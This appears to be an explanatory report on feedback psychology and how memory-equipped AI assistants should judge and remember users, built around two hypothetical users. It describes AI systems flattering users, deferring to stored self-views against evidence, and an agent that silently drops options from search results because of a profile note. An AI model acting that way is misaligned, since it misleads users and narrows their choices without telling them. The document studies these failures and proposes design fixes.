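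In a direct test, researchers would first ask several thousand people how organised they are and how sure they are of it. Some weeks later, they would invite back 400 people who were sure they were organised and 400 who were sure they weren't. Each person would describe a recent piece of work to two unlabelled assistants. One would judge it favourably and the other unfavourably, in equally warm and detailed answers, and the person would choose which assistant to continue with. Half of each group would have ten seconds to choose, and the other half would first spend two minutes writing down their reasons.

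If, with time to think, 80 per cent of people with positive self-views and 40 per cent of those with negative self-views chose the favourable assistant, the 40-point gap would be the self-verification effect. If the figures in the hurried groups were 80 and 70 per cent, the gap would be only 10 points. With 200 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on this 30-point drop would be about 12 points, so the researchers could be fairly confident that hurrying had made people more likely to choose praise.

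Researchers could test whether the absence of rejection matters by repeating the experiment and telling some participants that the answers came from people they were about to meet. If it does, participants with negative self-views should choose the favourable answer more often than they did with the assistants.

The researchers would also need a third assistant that offered to check the person's record before giving an opinion. Colin might prefer the unfavourable assistant to the favourable one only because he thought it was right. If he also preferred it to an assistant that would count his finished projects, that would be better evidence that he wanted confirmation, though he might just be so sure of the answer that counting seemed a waste of time.

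## Which style of feedback helps people?

People can enjoy a style of feedback and keep coming back for it without being any better off. A single remark can also help someone in some ways and harm them in others. Suppose an assistant tells Ruth that her latest story is exceptional. She has a happier evening, and after a dozen rejections she finds the nerve to send it out again. But the story is no better, her opinion of her talent is now less accurate, and her writing group may like her less if she repeats the compliment to them.

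Mood and self-knowledge are especially easy to confuse. Colin finished nine of last year's fourteen projects, or 64 per cent. If he guesses 20 per cent, he is 44 points too low. If an assistant convinced him he had finished everything, he would be far more cheerful but only slightly more accurate, because he would then be 36 points too high.

### Feedback and performance

In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 results, covering 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who gets feedback does better than about 66 per cent of people who don't. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse, too many to be due to chance.

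Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that telling people about their successes and telling them about their failures had different effects on average. They suggest that the effect of feedback depends on where it directs attention. In *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025) explain that, on this theory, feedback works best when it keeps people's attention on the task or on their motivation to do it. When it turns their attention to themselves, they often do worse.

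For example, if an editor tells Ruth that her second scene repeats her first, she will look at the scenes. If he says she is a born writer, or should give up, she will probably think about herself. The theory counts against both flattery ("You're so talented") and harsh confirmation ("You never finish anything") as ways of improving anyone's work, because both are about the person and give no guidance on what to do next.

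Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combined 994 results from 435 studies of feedback in education. They removed 35 extreme results. The most extreme came from research on music as a reward, and one was an effect of almost 12 standard deviations, which isn't believable for any kind of teaching. The remaining results averaged 0.48 standard deviations. About 17 per cent of the original results were negative, a smaller share than in Kluger and DeNisi's review, though that review wasn't limited to education.

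The effect depended heavily on how much information the feedback contained. The last column of the table again assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Kind of feedback | Number of results | Average effect (d) | Share of people without feedback whom the average recipient outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 59% |
| Whether an answer is right, and the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 | 68% |
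| The same, plus help with managing one's own attention, emotions or motivation | 42 | 0.99 | 84% |

Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that students benefit most when feedback helps them understand what they got wrong, why, and how to avoid it next time. The order of the three kinds of feedback is easier to believe than the exact effect sizes, because the largest effect comes from only 42 results and half of all the results date from 1985 or earlier. Journal articles also reported larger effects than dissertations (0.49 against 0.36), probably because disappointing results are harder to publish.

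Feedback had a smaller average effect on motivation (0.33). About a fifth of the motivation results were negative, and 86 per cent of the interventions behind them were rewards or punishments that contained little information. A reward such as a gold star can evidently leave someone less motivated than no feedback at all.

Software can give useful feedback. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) found an average effect of 0.41 across 116 interventions that delivered feedback digitally. Even simple feedback, such as whether an answer was right, worked better than none. An assistant with access to Colin's files could go further and point out, if it were true, that the nine projects he finished had deadlines and the five he abandoned didn't. That would give him something to change, regardless of how he sees himself.

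### Praise for ability and praise for effort

Praise can also be about the person or about what the person did. *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998) compared the two in six experiments. In the first, 128 children aged 10 to 12 worked on a set of pattern puzzles, and an experimenter told them all they had done very well. Some also heard "You must be smart at these problems", some heard "You must have worked hard at these problems", and the rest heard nothing more. The children then tried a harder set and were told they had done a lot worse. Finally, they did a third set, about as hard as the first.

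After the failure, children who had been told they were smart enjoyed the puzzles less, wanted to continue less and did worse on the last set than children who had been told they worked hard. Mueller and Dweck argue that praise for intelligence teaches children to judge their ability by their score, so they take a low score to mean they aren't clever. An assistant that calls Ruth gifted might have a similar effect, leading her to take the next rejection letter as a judgment of her talent as well as her story.

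Much advice to parents and teachers has been based on this finding, but it has not replicated well. In *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, Li and Bates repeated the procedure with 190 schoolchildren in Harbin, China. Children who were told they were smart did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse on the last set, a gap just short of statistical significance. Li and Bates estimate that the original gap was about 1.3 standard deviations. They found no reliable difference in how much the children enjoyed the puzzles or wanted to take them home. From three studies with 624 children in total, they conclude that praise for intelligence did not harm performance.

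*The effects of praise for effort versus praise for intelligence* (2019) reports another attempt at replication, with 108 Dutch vocational students whose average age was 17. The kind of praise made no difference to which problems they wanted to try next or to how well they did after failing. With fewer than 40 students in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect, but should have noticed one as large as the original. Teenagers may also hear praise for effort differently from younger children. Amemiya and Wang argued in 2018 that adolescents tend to take it as a sign that an adult thinks they have little ability.

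Other results favour praise for what people do over praise for who they are. *Not all praise is equal* describes an experiment in which children practised a physical skill, received praise or no feedback, and then failed at a harder version. Those praised for their effort and strategies practised for longer than those praised for themselves or given no feedback. When psychologists asked people to imagine failing at a task, those who had been praised for who they were reacted worst, while those who had been praised for what they did reacted much like a control group.

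Together, the experiments give little reason to fear that one compliment about intelligence will harm a child. They give somewhat better reason to prefer praise for what someone did, mainly because it seems less risky. It is less clear whether such praise makes people persist more than simply telling them they did well.

### Praise that goes too far

Adults often try to help an insecure child by praising more lavishly. In a 2014 study, Eddie Brummelman and colleagues had children copy a painting, then gave them notes about their drawings. Some notes called the drawing beautiful, and others called it incredibly beautiful. The children then chose between easier and harder pictures to copy. After the more lavish praise, children with low self-esteem tended to avoid the harder pictures, while children with high self-esteem were more inclined to try them.

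One explanation is that lavish praise sets a standard. A child who doubts himself may not expect to produce something incredible twice, so he may choose an easy picture to avoid being found out. Colin has a similar worry about disappointing an admiring manager. Brummelman and colleagues also found that adults gave more inflated praise to children with low self-esteem, the same children it discouraged. An assistant that responds to self-doubt with bigger compliments could make the same mistake.

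People can overpraise themselves too. In 2009 Wood, Perunovic and Lee had students repeat the sentence "I'm a lovable person". Students with low self-esteem felt worse than similar students who hadn't repeated it, and students with high self-esteem felt only a little better. Repeating the sentence may have reminded those with low self-esteem of the reasons they didn't believe it. That would fit self-verification theory, but in 2020 Flynn and Bordieri reported failing to replicate the finding. So it is safer to say that such statements do little for people with low self-esteem than that they do harm.

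### The case for thinking too well of oneself

Inaccurate praise might still help people if they are better off with a flattering view of themselves, even a mistaken one. Such a view might make Ruth more confident and more willing to persist, but it might also lead her to set unrealistic goals and see no need to improve.

Psychologists have combined results on inflated self-image from 299 samples, with 126,916 people in total. In the 237 studies of well-being, people who thought too well of themselves were slightly happier, more satisfied with life and less depressed (r = .18). This correlation accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences in well-being between people.

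Many studies relied on what people said about themselves, but this does not seem to explain the result. People who claim to be cleverer than average may be right, and those who exaggerate their intelligence may also exaggerate their happiness. Yet the correlation was .20 in 25 studies that compared self-ratings with an outside benchmark, such as a test score or other people's ratings. It was .12 when friends, relatives or professionals judged how well someone was doing, and .25 in six studies in which the judges were mental health experts.

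Depression could also be the cause, since depressed people tend to think badly of themselves. Researchers tested this in ten studies that followed 1,432 people over time. Those who thought too well of themselves at the start had slightly better well-being later, even after adjusting for their initial well-being (.14). That makes a real benefit more plausible, though something else, such as a loving family, could still cause both the flattering self-view and the later well-being.

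The results for relationships were mixed. Strangers tended to value people who overrated themselves, but people who had known them for a long time valued them no more than they valued others. People who overrated their competence and assertiveness seemed more capable to others but less warm, while those who overrated their kindness seemed kinder. If Ruth is vain only about her prose, a new writing group may be impressed by her for a few weeks and then tire of her.

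This research is the best argument for leaving Ruth's opinion of herself alone. It is a weaker argument for flattering her, because the studies compared people who already held different views of themselves and didn't test whether compliments improved anyone's life. The argument is weaker still for someone like Colin, because any benefit presumably depends on believing the flattering view, and he has believed the opposite for years.

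### The case for confirmation

An assistant that confirmed Colin's opinion of himself would at least be believable. It would also keep his self-image coherent and spare him the anxiety that unexpected praise can cause. It might even improve his work, as criticism seemed to do for the collage makers with low self-esteem.

Confirmation may also help relationships last. Ashokkumar and Swann cite Burke and Harrod (2005) as evidence that people with negative self-views were especially likely to divorce partners who didn't share those views.

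The same comfort can keep people in bad situations. Ashokkumar and Swann warn that people with negative self-views may put up with partners who disparage them and employers who exploit them, because the treatment seems to fit. Someone who feels understood by an unkind husband gains some predictability but suffers serious harm from the way he treats them.

People can get most of the benefits of confirmation from an accurate self-view. If Colin came to believe that he finishes about two thirds of what he starts, and his wife and colleagues agreed, he could predict his own behaviour better than he can now. The anxiety would come from the change, before he had settled into the new view. The argument for confirmation is therefore a good reason to change someone's mind slowly and to acknowledge what they have got right about themselves, but a much weaker reason to leave them with a mistake.

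### How people with low self-esteem can accept good news

If people reject praise because it clashes with what they believe, presenting it differently might avoid this. Ashokkumar and Swann describe several experiments on this idea. In 2015 Zunick, Fazio and Vasey asked people to think of a past success, for example in public speaking, and to write about why they had succeeded. People with negative self-views then rated their ability higher and persisted after a later failure.

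On this account, the exercise works because the question presupposes that the success was the person's own doing. Colin will say no if someone asks whether he is good at finishing things, but if they ask why he was able to finish the fence, he has to look for a reason. He might say, "I'd told the neighbours it would be up by Easter," and he could do the same for another task.

Marigold, Holmes and Ross had used a similar method with couples in 2007. They asked people to recall a compliment from their partner and write about why the partner admired them. People with low self-esteem felt happier, thought better of themselves and rated the relationship more highly, and the effects were still there two weeks later. In a follow-up published in 2010, the exercise also made them less likely to behave badly when they felt the relationship was under threat. Ashokkumar and Swann think writing about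 the reasons turned a single remark, "She said I was thoughtful", into a lasting opinion, "She appreciates that I am thoughtful".

Both exercises encourage people to think abstractly. But Kille, Eibach, Wood and Holmes found in 2017 that people with low self-esteem took more pleasure in a compliment when they thought about it concretely, as a remark about particular behaviour, than when they thought about it abstractly. When they thought about it concretely, they were just as pleased as people with high self-esteem.

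The results seem to conflict because the participants were thinking about different questions. Suppose Colin's Italian teacher calls him dependable. If he considers the compliment abstractly, he asks himself whether he is a dependable person. He has believed since school that he isn't, so he rejects the compliment. If he considers it concretely, he remembers that he came to all ten lessons, and he can enjoy the compliment without deciding what kind of person he is.

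Asking Colin why he came to all ten lessons is also abstract, but it has him explain something he already accepts rather than judge whether the compliment is true. Similarly, asking why his teacher admires him takes the admiration as given. Ashokkumar and Swann pass on the researchers' warning that abstract thinking helps only if it directs people towards a favourable generalisation. Without that direction, Colin would probably generalise unfavourably and decide that the lessons must have been easy.

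This suggests starting with the concrete fact and then asking for the reason. Colin can check a statement like "You came to all ten lessons." Once he agrees, an assistant could ask what kept him going. Opening with "You're a very dependable person" would start the argument before he had accepted anything. The experiments tested the two steps separately, so this order is only a reasonable guess.

An assistant also can't easily copy the exercise with couples, since it isn't clear that assistants admire anyone. It could still ask Colin why his teacher admires him.

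Ashokkumar and Swann say that the benefits of these techniques have so far been short-lived, and that psychologists still know very little about how to raise self-esteem permanently. A higher rating of one's ability is also an improvement only if the earlier rating was too low. Asking Ruth why her best paragraph succeeded could help her write another good one, but it could also persuade her that the paragraph is typical of her work. She would learn more from being asked why one story works and another doesn't.

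### What feedback from AI changes

The experiments on quarrels and friendships suggest that AI that flatters people can affect their relationships as well as their mood. Other studies have tested whether AI feedback makes people more accurate or helps them learn.

In Schwardmann and John Conlon's experiment on AI advice, each person made ten decisions. Some had a correct answer, such as how much tax a hypothetical person owed. On these, a chat of about three minutes reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. The chat also made people more certain, by 0.14 standard deviations on these decisions and 0.12 on decisions that depended on their own preferences.

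The researchers gave a second version of the chatbot an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. Of the considerations it raised, 77 per cent favoured the person's first inclination, compared with 62 per cent for the ordinary version. It increased people's certainty more than the ordinary version did and reduced their errors less, though the difference in errors wasn't always statistically significant. People found it less useful and less enjoyable, even though participants in several other experiments preferred the more affirming assistant.

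The chatbot's choice of arguments seems to have mattered more than its flattery, since the share of supporting arguments better predicted how much the advice moved people away from their first inclination. If that holds for self-views, an assistant could speak warmly to Colin without doing much harm, as long as it mentioned all fourteen projects. But no one in the experiment was deciding what to think of themselves, and people may be less open to arguments about their own character than about somebody else's tax bill.

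In education, Kaliisa and colleagues combined 41 studies with 4,813 students to compare feedback from AI with feedback from people. The difference in learning was 0.25 standard deviations in favour of AI (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.60), while students' opinions of the feedback slightly favoured people (−0.20, from −0.67 to 0.27). Neither difference was statistically significant.

These findings suggest that students can learn from AI feedback even if they don't especially like it. They don't establish that AI and human feedback work equally well, because the range for learning runs from a small disadvantage for AI to a considerable advantage. The results also varied a great deal between studies, so the average is a poor guide to how well any particular tool works.

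The content of feedback probably matters more than its source. Kaliisa and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Guo and Wang in which teachers of English in China compared ChatGPT's comments on students' essays with their own. ChatGPT wrote more and gave more instructions and praise, while the teachers more often gave information and asked questions. If an assistant's comments on Ruth's story are mostly praise and instructions, she may end up with a tidier story without getting better at judging her next one.

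### Styles of feedback compared

The table shows which styles of feedback people choose and what effect each style has. Evidence about preferences is missing for several of the more useful styles, partly because researchers have mostly offered people a choice between praise and criticism.

| Style | Example | Who chooses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | "You're a gifted writer." | Just over half of people, when they could also choose a neutral or challenging assistant | Usually feels good. Contains little that could improve performance, and can make people surer that they are right. |
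| Lavish praise for someone who doubts themselves | "That's the best plan I've ever seen." | Unclear. People with negative self-views often like praise at first and then distrust it. | May put them off harder tasks. |
| Confirmation of a harsh self-view | "Yes, you do tend to give up." | Many people who are sure of the self-view and have time to think. Untested with assistants. | Can feel more believable than praise, but leaves a mistake in place. |
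| Praise for effort or strategy | "Planning the scenes first paid off." | Not tested | May help people persist after failure. Results are mixed. |
| Frank assessment | "This is competent but not exceptional." | A minority, in most comparisons. Tone may be part of the reason. | Can correct a mistaken self-view, if the person accepts it. |
| Detailed information about the task | "The second scene repeats the first, so cut it or change what she wants." | Not tested separately from tone | Has the largest average effect on learning. |
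| Concrete praise | "You came to all ten lessons." | Not tested as a choice, but people with low self-esteem enjoyed compliments more when they thought about them this way | Lets people accept good news without first changing their view of themselves. |
| Asking why a success happened | "What kept you going?" | Not tested | Raised people's ratings of their ability and helped them persist after failure, at least for a while. Could inflate the view of someone who already overrates themselves. |

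## How should a personal agent remember its user and give feedback?

Colin's assistant has a note that he struggles to finish projects. Whether the note strengthens his low opinion of himself depends partly on the assistant's developers, who decide what the software saves, how long it keeps notes and when it gives them to the model. Bensal et al., Xiang et al. and Pulipaka et al. each tried to make memory less misleading and checked whether their changes also made it less useful.

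| Change | Tested by | Effect on deference to stored views | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that memories may be mere opinions | Bensal and colleagues | Sycophantic answers fell from 41.0% to 26.5% | Correct recall fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
| Save the assistant's remarks as well as the user's | Bensal and colleagues | Fell from 41.0% to 20.3% | Rose from 73.6% to 75.2% |
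| Replace notes with summaries of conversations | Bensal and colleagues | Fell from 41.0% to 12.8% | Rose from 73.6% to 75.7% |
| Tell the model to use memory only when appropriate | Xiang and colleagues | Where memory conflicted with evidence, performance rose by 31.6 points with the whole conversation and 9.8 with one memory system | Performance on personalised tasks fell by 13 to 21 points |
| Supply only memories very similar to the question | Pulipaka and colleagues | Failures fell from 88% to 14% | Failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97% |
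| Have another model choose the relevant memories | Pulipaka and colleagues | Almost no change | Failures rose from 19% to 27% |

The sycophancy rates in the first three rows are for moral questions, with notes from the commercial system Mem0. Recall is the model's share of correct answers to 1,986 multiple-choice questions about long past conversations. Most of these tests concerned facts, preferences and moral dilemmas, so they are only a rough guide to how an agent would handle users' beliefs about themselves.

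### Store events, not verdicts

"Struggles to complete projects" is a conclusion about Colin. "Gave up on a bookcase in March" and "put up the garden fence in April" are events, and anyone who knows about both events can see that the conclusion is too sweeping.

In the closest test of this idea, GPT-5.2 wrote a prose summary of each stretch of conversation, including what the assistant had said. The summaries worked better than ordinary notes, and extra space doesn't explain why, since both were about equally compressed. A summary of Colin's evening would probably mention the nine finished projects as well as his complaint. But the summaries also contained opinions, so the test didn't cleanly compare events with traits. They also couldn't account for later changes, and Bensal and colleagues expect contradictions to build up as the history grows.

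A stored verdict may mislead an agent even when the events are stored next to it. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tasks, a user's preference conflicted with factual evidence, as when someone's favourite laptop has worse specifications than another. With Mem0, the small model Qwen3-8B was right in 70 per cent of the cases where it received only the evidence, but in 36 per cent of those where it also received the preference. The first figure is rough because it covers only about 3 per cent of all cases. The result is still a reason to leave the verdict out when the software has the events.

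But events take up more room, and counting them can mislead. Osler (2025) points out in *Knowing oneself through and with AI* that self-tracking devices select what is easy to measure, so a step count comes to stand for fitness. A count of Colin's finished projects would similarly give a shelf and a degree the same weight. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers, reports that fitness and mood trackers often led to anxiety and self-criticism. The assistant should probably bring up Colin's record only when it is useful, rather than show him a completion rate every morning.

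### Record who said it

A note should show whether Colin said something, the assistant said it, or the software inferred it. Mem0 takes its notes mainly from the user's side of the conversation. Bensal and colleagues relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's before passing them to Mem0, so that the assistant's corrections would get into memory, and sycophantic answers fell by half.

But the notes then recorded both opinions as the user's. Colin's notes might record him as thinking both that he never finishes anything and that he finishes most things. Bensal and colleagues therefore don't recommend the method for real products. They think it worked simply because the correction got into the memory, and they suggest developing a version that tracks which speaker said what.

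Such a note might read, "On 3 March, after giving up on a bookcase, Colin said he never finishes anything. The assistant counted nine finished projects out of fourteen. Colin said those were the easy ones." This is longer than "struggles to complete projects", but it shows that the claim is Colin's and that there is evidence against it. Labeling inferences would also help, because the software could delete its own guesses first when new evidence contradicts them.

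Giving the model one general warning about memory is simpler than labelling every entry. Bensal and colleagues' warning lowered recall by only one point, whereas Xiang and colleagues' instruction lowered scores on personalised tasks by at least 13 points, but the two tests measured different things. A model may remember that Colin is free on Tuesdays and still be less likely to use this when it recommends a class after a warning. With labels on individual entries, it could treat his self-criticism with caution and still use what it knows about his free evenings, though neither team compared labels with a general warning.

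### Date entries and let some of them lapse

People change their minds, and memory systems handle this badly. Xiang and colleagues tested memory systems on conversations in which a user's preference changed. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash relied on the outdated preference in 16 per cent of cases when it could read the whole conversation, 41 per cent when it used Mem0's notes, and 49 per cent when it used notes from another system, LightMem.

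A date on each entry would help a model tell old from new, but removing the old entry may work better. With the memory software Mem0, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer in 53 per cent of cases when it received only the updated preference, and in 26 per cent when it received both versions. These figures don't directly test expiry dates, because Mem0 happened to retrieve different entries in different cases, and the cases where it retrieved only the updated preference may have been easier.

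Old records can affect a person as well as a model. Osler imagines someone who has kept digital diaries, artwork and mood records through years of depression. That person might find it harder to form a new story about being happy because the old one is so well documented. But Osler also cites Anna Bortolan's point that keeping records can help, since a mood tracker can remind a depressed person that their low periods have passed before.

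One way to get both benefits is to keep old entries in an archive that the user can open, but stop giving them to the model by default. How long an entry stays active should depend on its content. An entry about a nut allergy should never expire, but "I never finish anything" could lapse after three months. If Colin repeats the complaint, the entry shouldn't renew automatically, because he may be repeating what the assistant has told him. The drawback is that Colin will sometimes have to explain again something he wanted the assistant to remember.

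### Keep self-judgements out of tasks they don't bear on

An agent should leave out memories that are irrelevant to the question, such as a remark about a bookcase when the user asks about physiotherapy exercises. Pulipaka and colleagues tried two filters for this. One measured how similar each memory was in meaning to the question and passed on only those above a threshold. At the strictest setting, irrelevant memories stopped distorting answers, but the filter also blocked nearly all the helpful ones, which is close to turning memory off.

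The other filter was a second model that chose which memories to pass on. It cut distortion by irrelevant memories from 50 to 31 per cent of cases, but left sycophancy almost unchanged. That makes sense if the beliefs that cause sycophancy are usually relevant to the question. Colin's belief that he never finishes anything seems relevant to whether he should take an Italian course, so a relevance filter would let it through.

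Pulipaka and colleagues produced a more selective instruction with an automatic method that revised a prompt after examining which answers had failed and why. The final prompt told the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's subjective beliefs as "factual truth". It preserved more of the benefit of memory than an instruction to ignore memories by default. But the method revised the prompt using 60 cases from the benchmark itself, so the prompt might do less well elsewhere.

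Results for different models suggest that the trade-off between using helpful memories and ignoring irrelevant ones isn't fixed. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use a helpful memory in only 2 per cent of cases, and irrelevant memories distorted its answers in 18 per cent. GPT-4o's answers were distorted slightly less often (13 per cent), but it missed 53 per cent of the helpful memories. Across 18 models, the two kinds of failure were weakly correlated (r = −0.38).

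Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers may need to withhold the user profile when a task requires correcting the user. Models don't seem to become more careful on their own when more is at stake, since a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on high-stakes messages and 6.9 on medium-stakes ones. For Colin, a sensible rule would be to give the model his self-criticism only when he asks about himself, and to include his record with it.

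### Let users see and correct the profile

MIST's tests with simulated users showed that corrections work if users make them. But people whose self-views are mistaken have the least reason to make their profile accurate. Colin would read "struggles to complete projects" and agree. Ruth might find that the software had called her a competent amateur and change this to "exceptional writer".

The software could show the entry next to the evidence and ask, "You said in March that you never finish anything, but you finished nine of fourteen projects last year. Should I keep this note?" Colin might still keep it. Asking once every few months is probably enough, since weekly questions would be tiresome.

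Checking the profile automatically looks harder. Bensal and colleagues trained small models to read the notes and predict which would mislead an assistant, but in most cases the models did little better than guessing. Asking the assistant to reconsider its answer is no substitute. When Xiang and colleagues followed up answers with "Are you sure?", average performance fell by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system, with the largest losses in personalised tasks.

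### Warmth without agreement

A friend can be kind to Colin without agreeing with him, but training can lead a model to treat kindness as agreement. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the AI-written criteria for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. Of the 20 values, supportiveness had the largest effect on inappropriate agreement, at 6.0 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

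The connection may be avoidable. Mentorship was the only value whose criteria did not raise inappropriate agreement above the level for neutral criteria, perhaps because a good mentor is supposed to correct people. This single result could be chance. Still, developers could reward an answer for recognising how someone feels and score its accuracy separately.

Suppose Colin tells his assistant that he has given up on the bookcase and that he never finishes anything. The assistant could agree and say, "That does seem to be a pattern. Maybe stick to smaller projects for now." If Colin is sure of his belief and has time to think, he will probably find this perceptive. But the reply may also sting, and it would not help him discover that he is wrong.

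Praise would sound more like "You're far too hard on yourself. You're one of the most determined people I know." Colin would probably distrust this after thinking about it, and his objections could add more failures to his profile. The praise could also put him off harder projects.

The assistant could also contradict him flatly: "That's not true. You finished nine of your fourteen projects last year." This is accurate, he can check it, and it might persuade someone with only mild doubts about himself. But Colin has been sure since school, and he is ready to answer that those nine were the easy ones. He may also feel that the assistant has missed the point, since he is upset about a bookcase.

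In a fourth reply, the agent acknowledges the feeling and then gives specific evidence: "It's miserable to give up on something after so many weekends. You did drop five projects last year. You also finished nine, and the fence took you six weeks. What kept you going with that one?" The agent admits what Colin has got right, so he has less to argue with. Six weeks of work on a fence is hard to dismiss as easy. The agent then asks him to explain his success rather than accept a new opinion of himself.

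Research on each element suggests that the fourth reply has the best chance of changing his mind, but nobody has tested the combination on people like Colin. In experiments on similar exercises, the benefits were short-lived. One good reply might move him from "never" to "often don't", but a bad week could move him back.

The reply also depends on the facts. If Colin had finished only two of fourteen projects, the assistant shouldn't try to present them in a flattering way. It could say that two is a low number and that each had someone waiting for the result, then suggest that he ask a friend to expect the next one.

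Ruth's case is different because agreeing with her is nearly the same as praising her. Suppose she pastes in a draft and calls it her best work yet, but its second scene repeats the first.

| Version | Reply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | "Yes, this is your strongest story." | She is pleased and surer of her opinion. The second scene stays as it is. |
| Praising | "You have a rare gift." | Much the same, and she may take the next rejection as a verdict on her gift. |
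| Contradicting | "This is weak, and you're not as good as you think." | She thinks about herself instead of the story, and may take her next draft to a more agreeable assistant. |
| Acknowledging, with specifics | "The quarrel in the first scene works because neither sister says what she wants. The second scene has the same quarrel again. What could change between them?" | She has something to fix. Her opinion of her talent may not move much, but the next draft gives her better evidence about it. |

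Only the last version would help her write a better story. It also avoids the question of whether she is exceptional. If she asks directly, the assistant should tell her that the draft is competent but not yet exceptional, and show her where it falls short.

### Options that never appear

An agent that searches, books and answers mail can confirm a user's self-image without commenting on it. Osler describes how TikTok shows more pottery videos to someone with a passing interest in them, until pottery seems like part of who they are. Osler calls this kind of influence "narrative railroading".

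Colin's agent could do something similar by leaving things out. Suppose it finds twelve Italian courses, four of them two-week tasters and eight that last a term or more. Because of the note about unfinished projects, it lists only the tasters, and Colin picks one. The agent then records that he prefers short courses. When he looks for a course next year, his choice counts as evidence for the filter, although he never saw the longer courses.

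The missed chances add up. Suppose Colin would otherwise have started one long course a year, with a 60 per cent chance of finishing each. Over five years, the chance of finishing at least one would be

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99.

A single finished course would disprove "never", but if the agent never shows him a long course, he has no chance of finishing one.

The same goes for jobs and invitations. The agent might skip a vacancy for a project manager, or draft a polite refusal when the allotment society asks him to organise its summer fair, and both decisions would look considerate. Ruth's agent could fail her in the opposite way, by ignoring workshops on revision because her profile describes her as exceptional, and submitting her stories only to the most selective magazines. She would miss smaller magazines whose editors might have sent her comments.

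Tests that cover only a model's replies would miss all of this. Pulipaka and colleagues, for example, did not evaluate agents that use tools or plan several steps ahead.

Developers could start by separating users' constraints from their judgements of themselves. An agent has good reason to leave out a Thursday course if the user "can't do Thursdays", but a note that the user "doesn't finish things" is a poor reason to leave out a long one. If the agent does filter on a self-judgement, it could tell the user: "I left out eight longer courses because of a note that you struggle to finish things. Do you want to see them?" It should also ask before it declines an invitation on those grounds. Colin would then have more messages to read, which is a drawback in a program meant to save him time.

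### Who should decide?

Colin is an adult and doesn't owe his assistant an explanation if he wants a two-week taster. He may be busy, or he may like trying things and have no wish to finish them. Sometimes "I never finish anything" is just a grumble, and an assistant that treated every gloomy remark as an error to correct would be condescending and probably exhausting.

The assistant can also be wrong. It might count a project as finished because Colin stopped editing the file, or miss that his wife put up most of the fence. Sun and colleagues found that models tend to overstate what the evidence shows about people, so an assistant with this tendency shouldn't overrule people about their own characters.

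The company behind the assistant is also a concern. Osler recounts Robert Clowes's story of a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on an app to remember his favourite places in New York. The app changes its subscription model and replaces his list with popular tourist spots. If a company can use an assistant to change how Colin sees himself for his own good, it can also do so to sell him things.

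The argument against leaving everything to the user is that an assistant that always satisfies the latest request may defeat the user's own aims. On Sunday Colin wants to learn Italian, but at eleven on Tuesday night he asks for a list of everything he has ever given up on. Ruth wants to publish a story, but an hour after a rejection she may want only to hear that the editor was a fool. Some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed kept going back for reassurance they knew was flattering.

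People also can't choose between options they don't know about. The filter removed the eight long courses before Colin saw them, so an agent that treats his choice as a rejection of those courses is deferring to the filter.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the assistant may add information but not withhold options or make the decision. If it tells Colin that he finished nine projects, he is free to ignore it. Hiding the tasters so that he has to pick a long course would be paternalistic, and so would hiding the long courses, even though that looks like deference. The remaining question is whether the assistant should mention the evidence again next month if Colin has already heard and dismissed it.

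A middle course is to let users choose settings in advance. On a calm day, Colin could tell the assistant, "When I run myself down, remind me what I've finished, once, and then drop it." Ruth could ask it to comment on her scenes before saying anything about her talent. *AI-Mediated Self* describes Zimmerman's "design for the self", an approach that aims to help people become the person they want to be. Following that approach, the settings could include what the user hopes to become as well as what tone they like.

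Colin's self-view will also affect the settings he chooses. He might ask the assistant to be blunt with him about being a quitter, and Ruth might choose "encouraging". The settings should therefore control tone, timing and how often the assistant raises a subject, but not the facts it gives. Users should be able to change them at any time, though a change made late at night could wait until morning if the user had agreed to that beforehand. Someone in a crisis needs a different response from the one they chose when calm. It is unknown whether such settings would make anyone's self-view more accurate.

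### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

Both companies publish documents on how they want their models to behave. OpenAI introduced the current version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists its five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI defines supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection of the Model Spec covers how a model should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want.

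OpenAI was already concerned about flattery in earlier versions. In February 2025 it wrote that an assistant shouldn't say yes to everything and may politely push back when a request goes against the user's best interests. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A request for a course "for someone who never finishes anything" contains such a premise.

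In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. Colin's request is difficult because faithfulness to his intent seems to favour the short course he asked for, while supporting his agency favours showing him the long ones as well.

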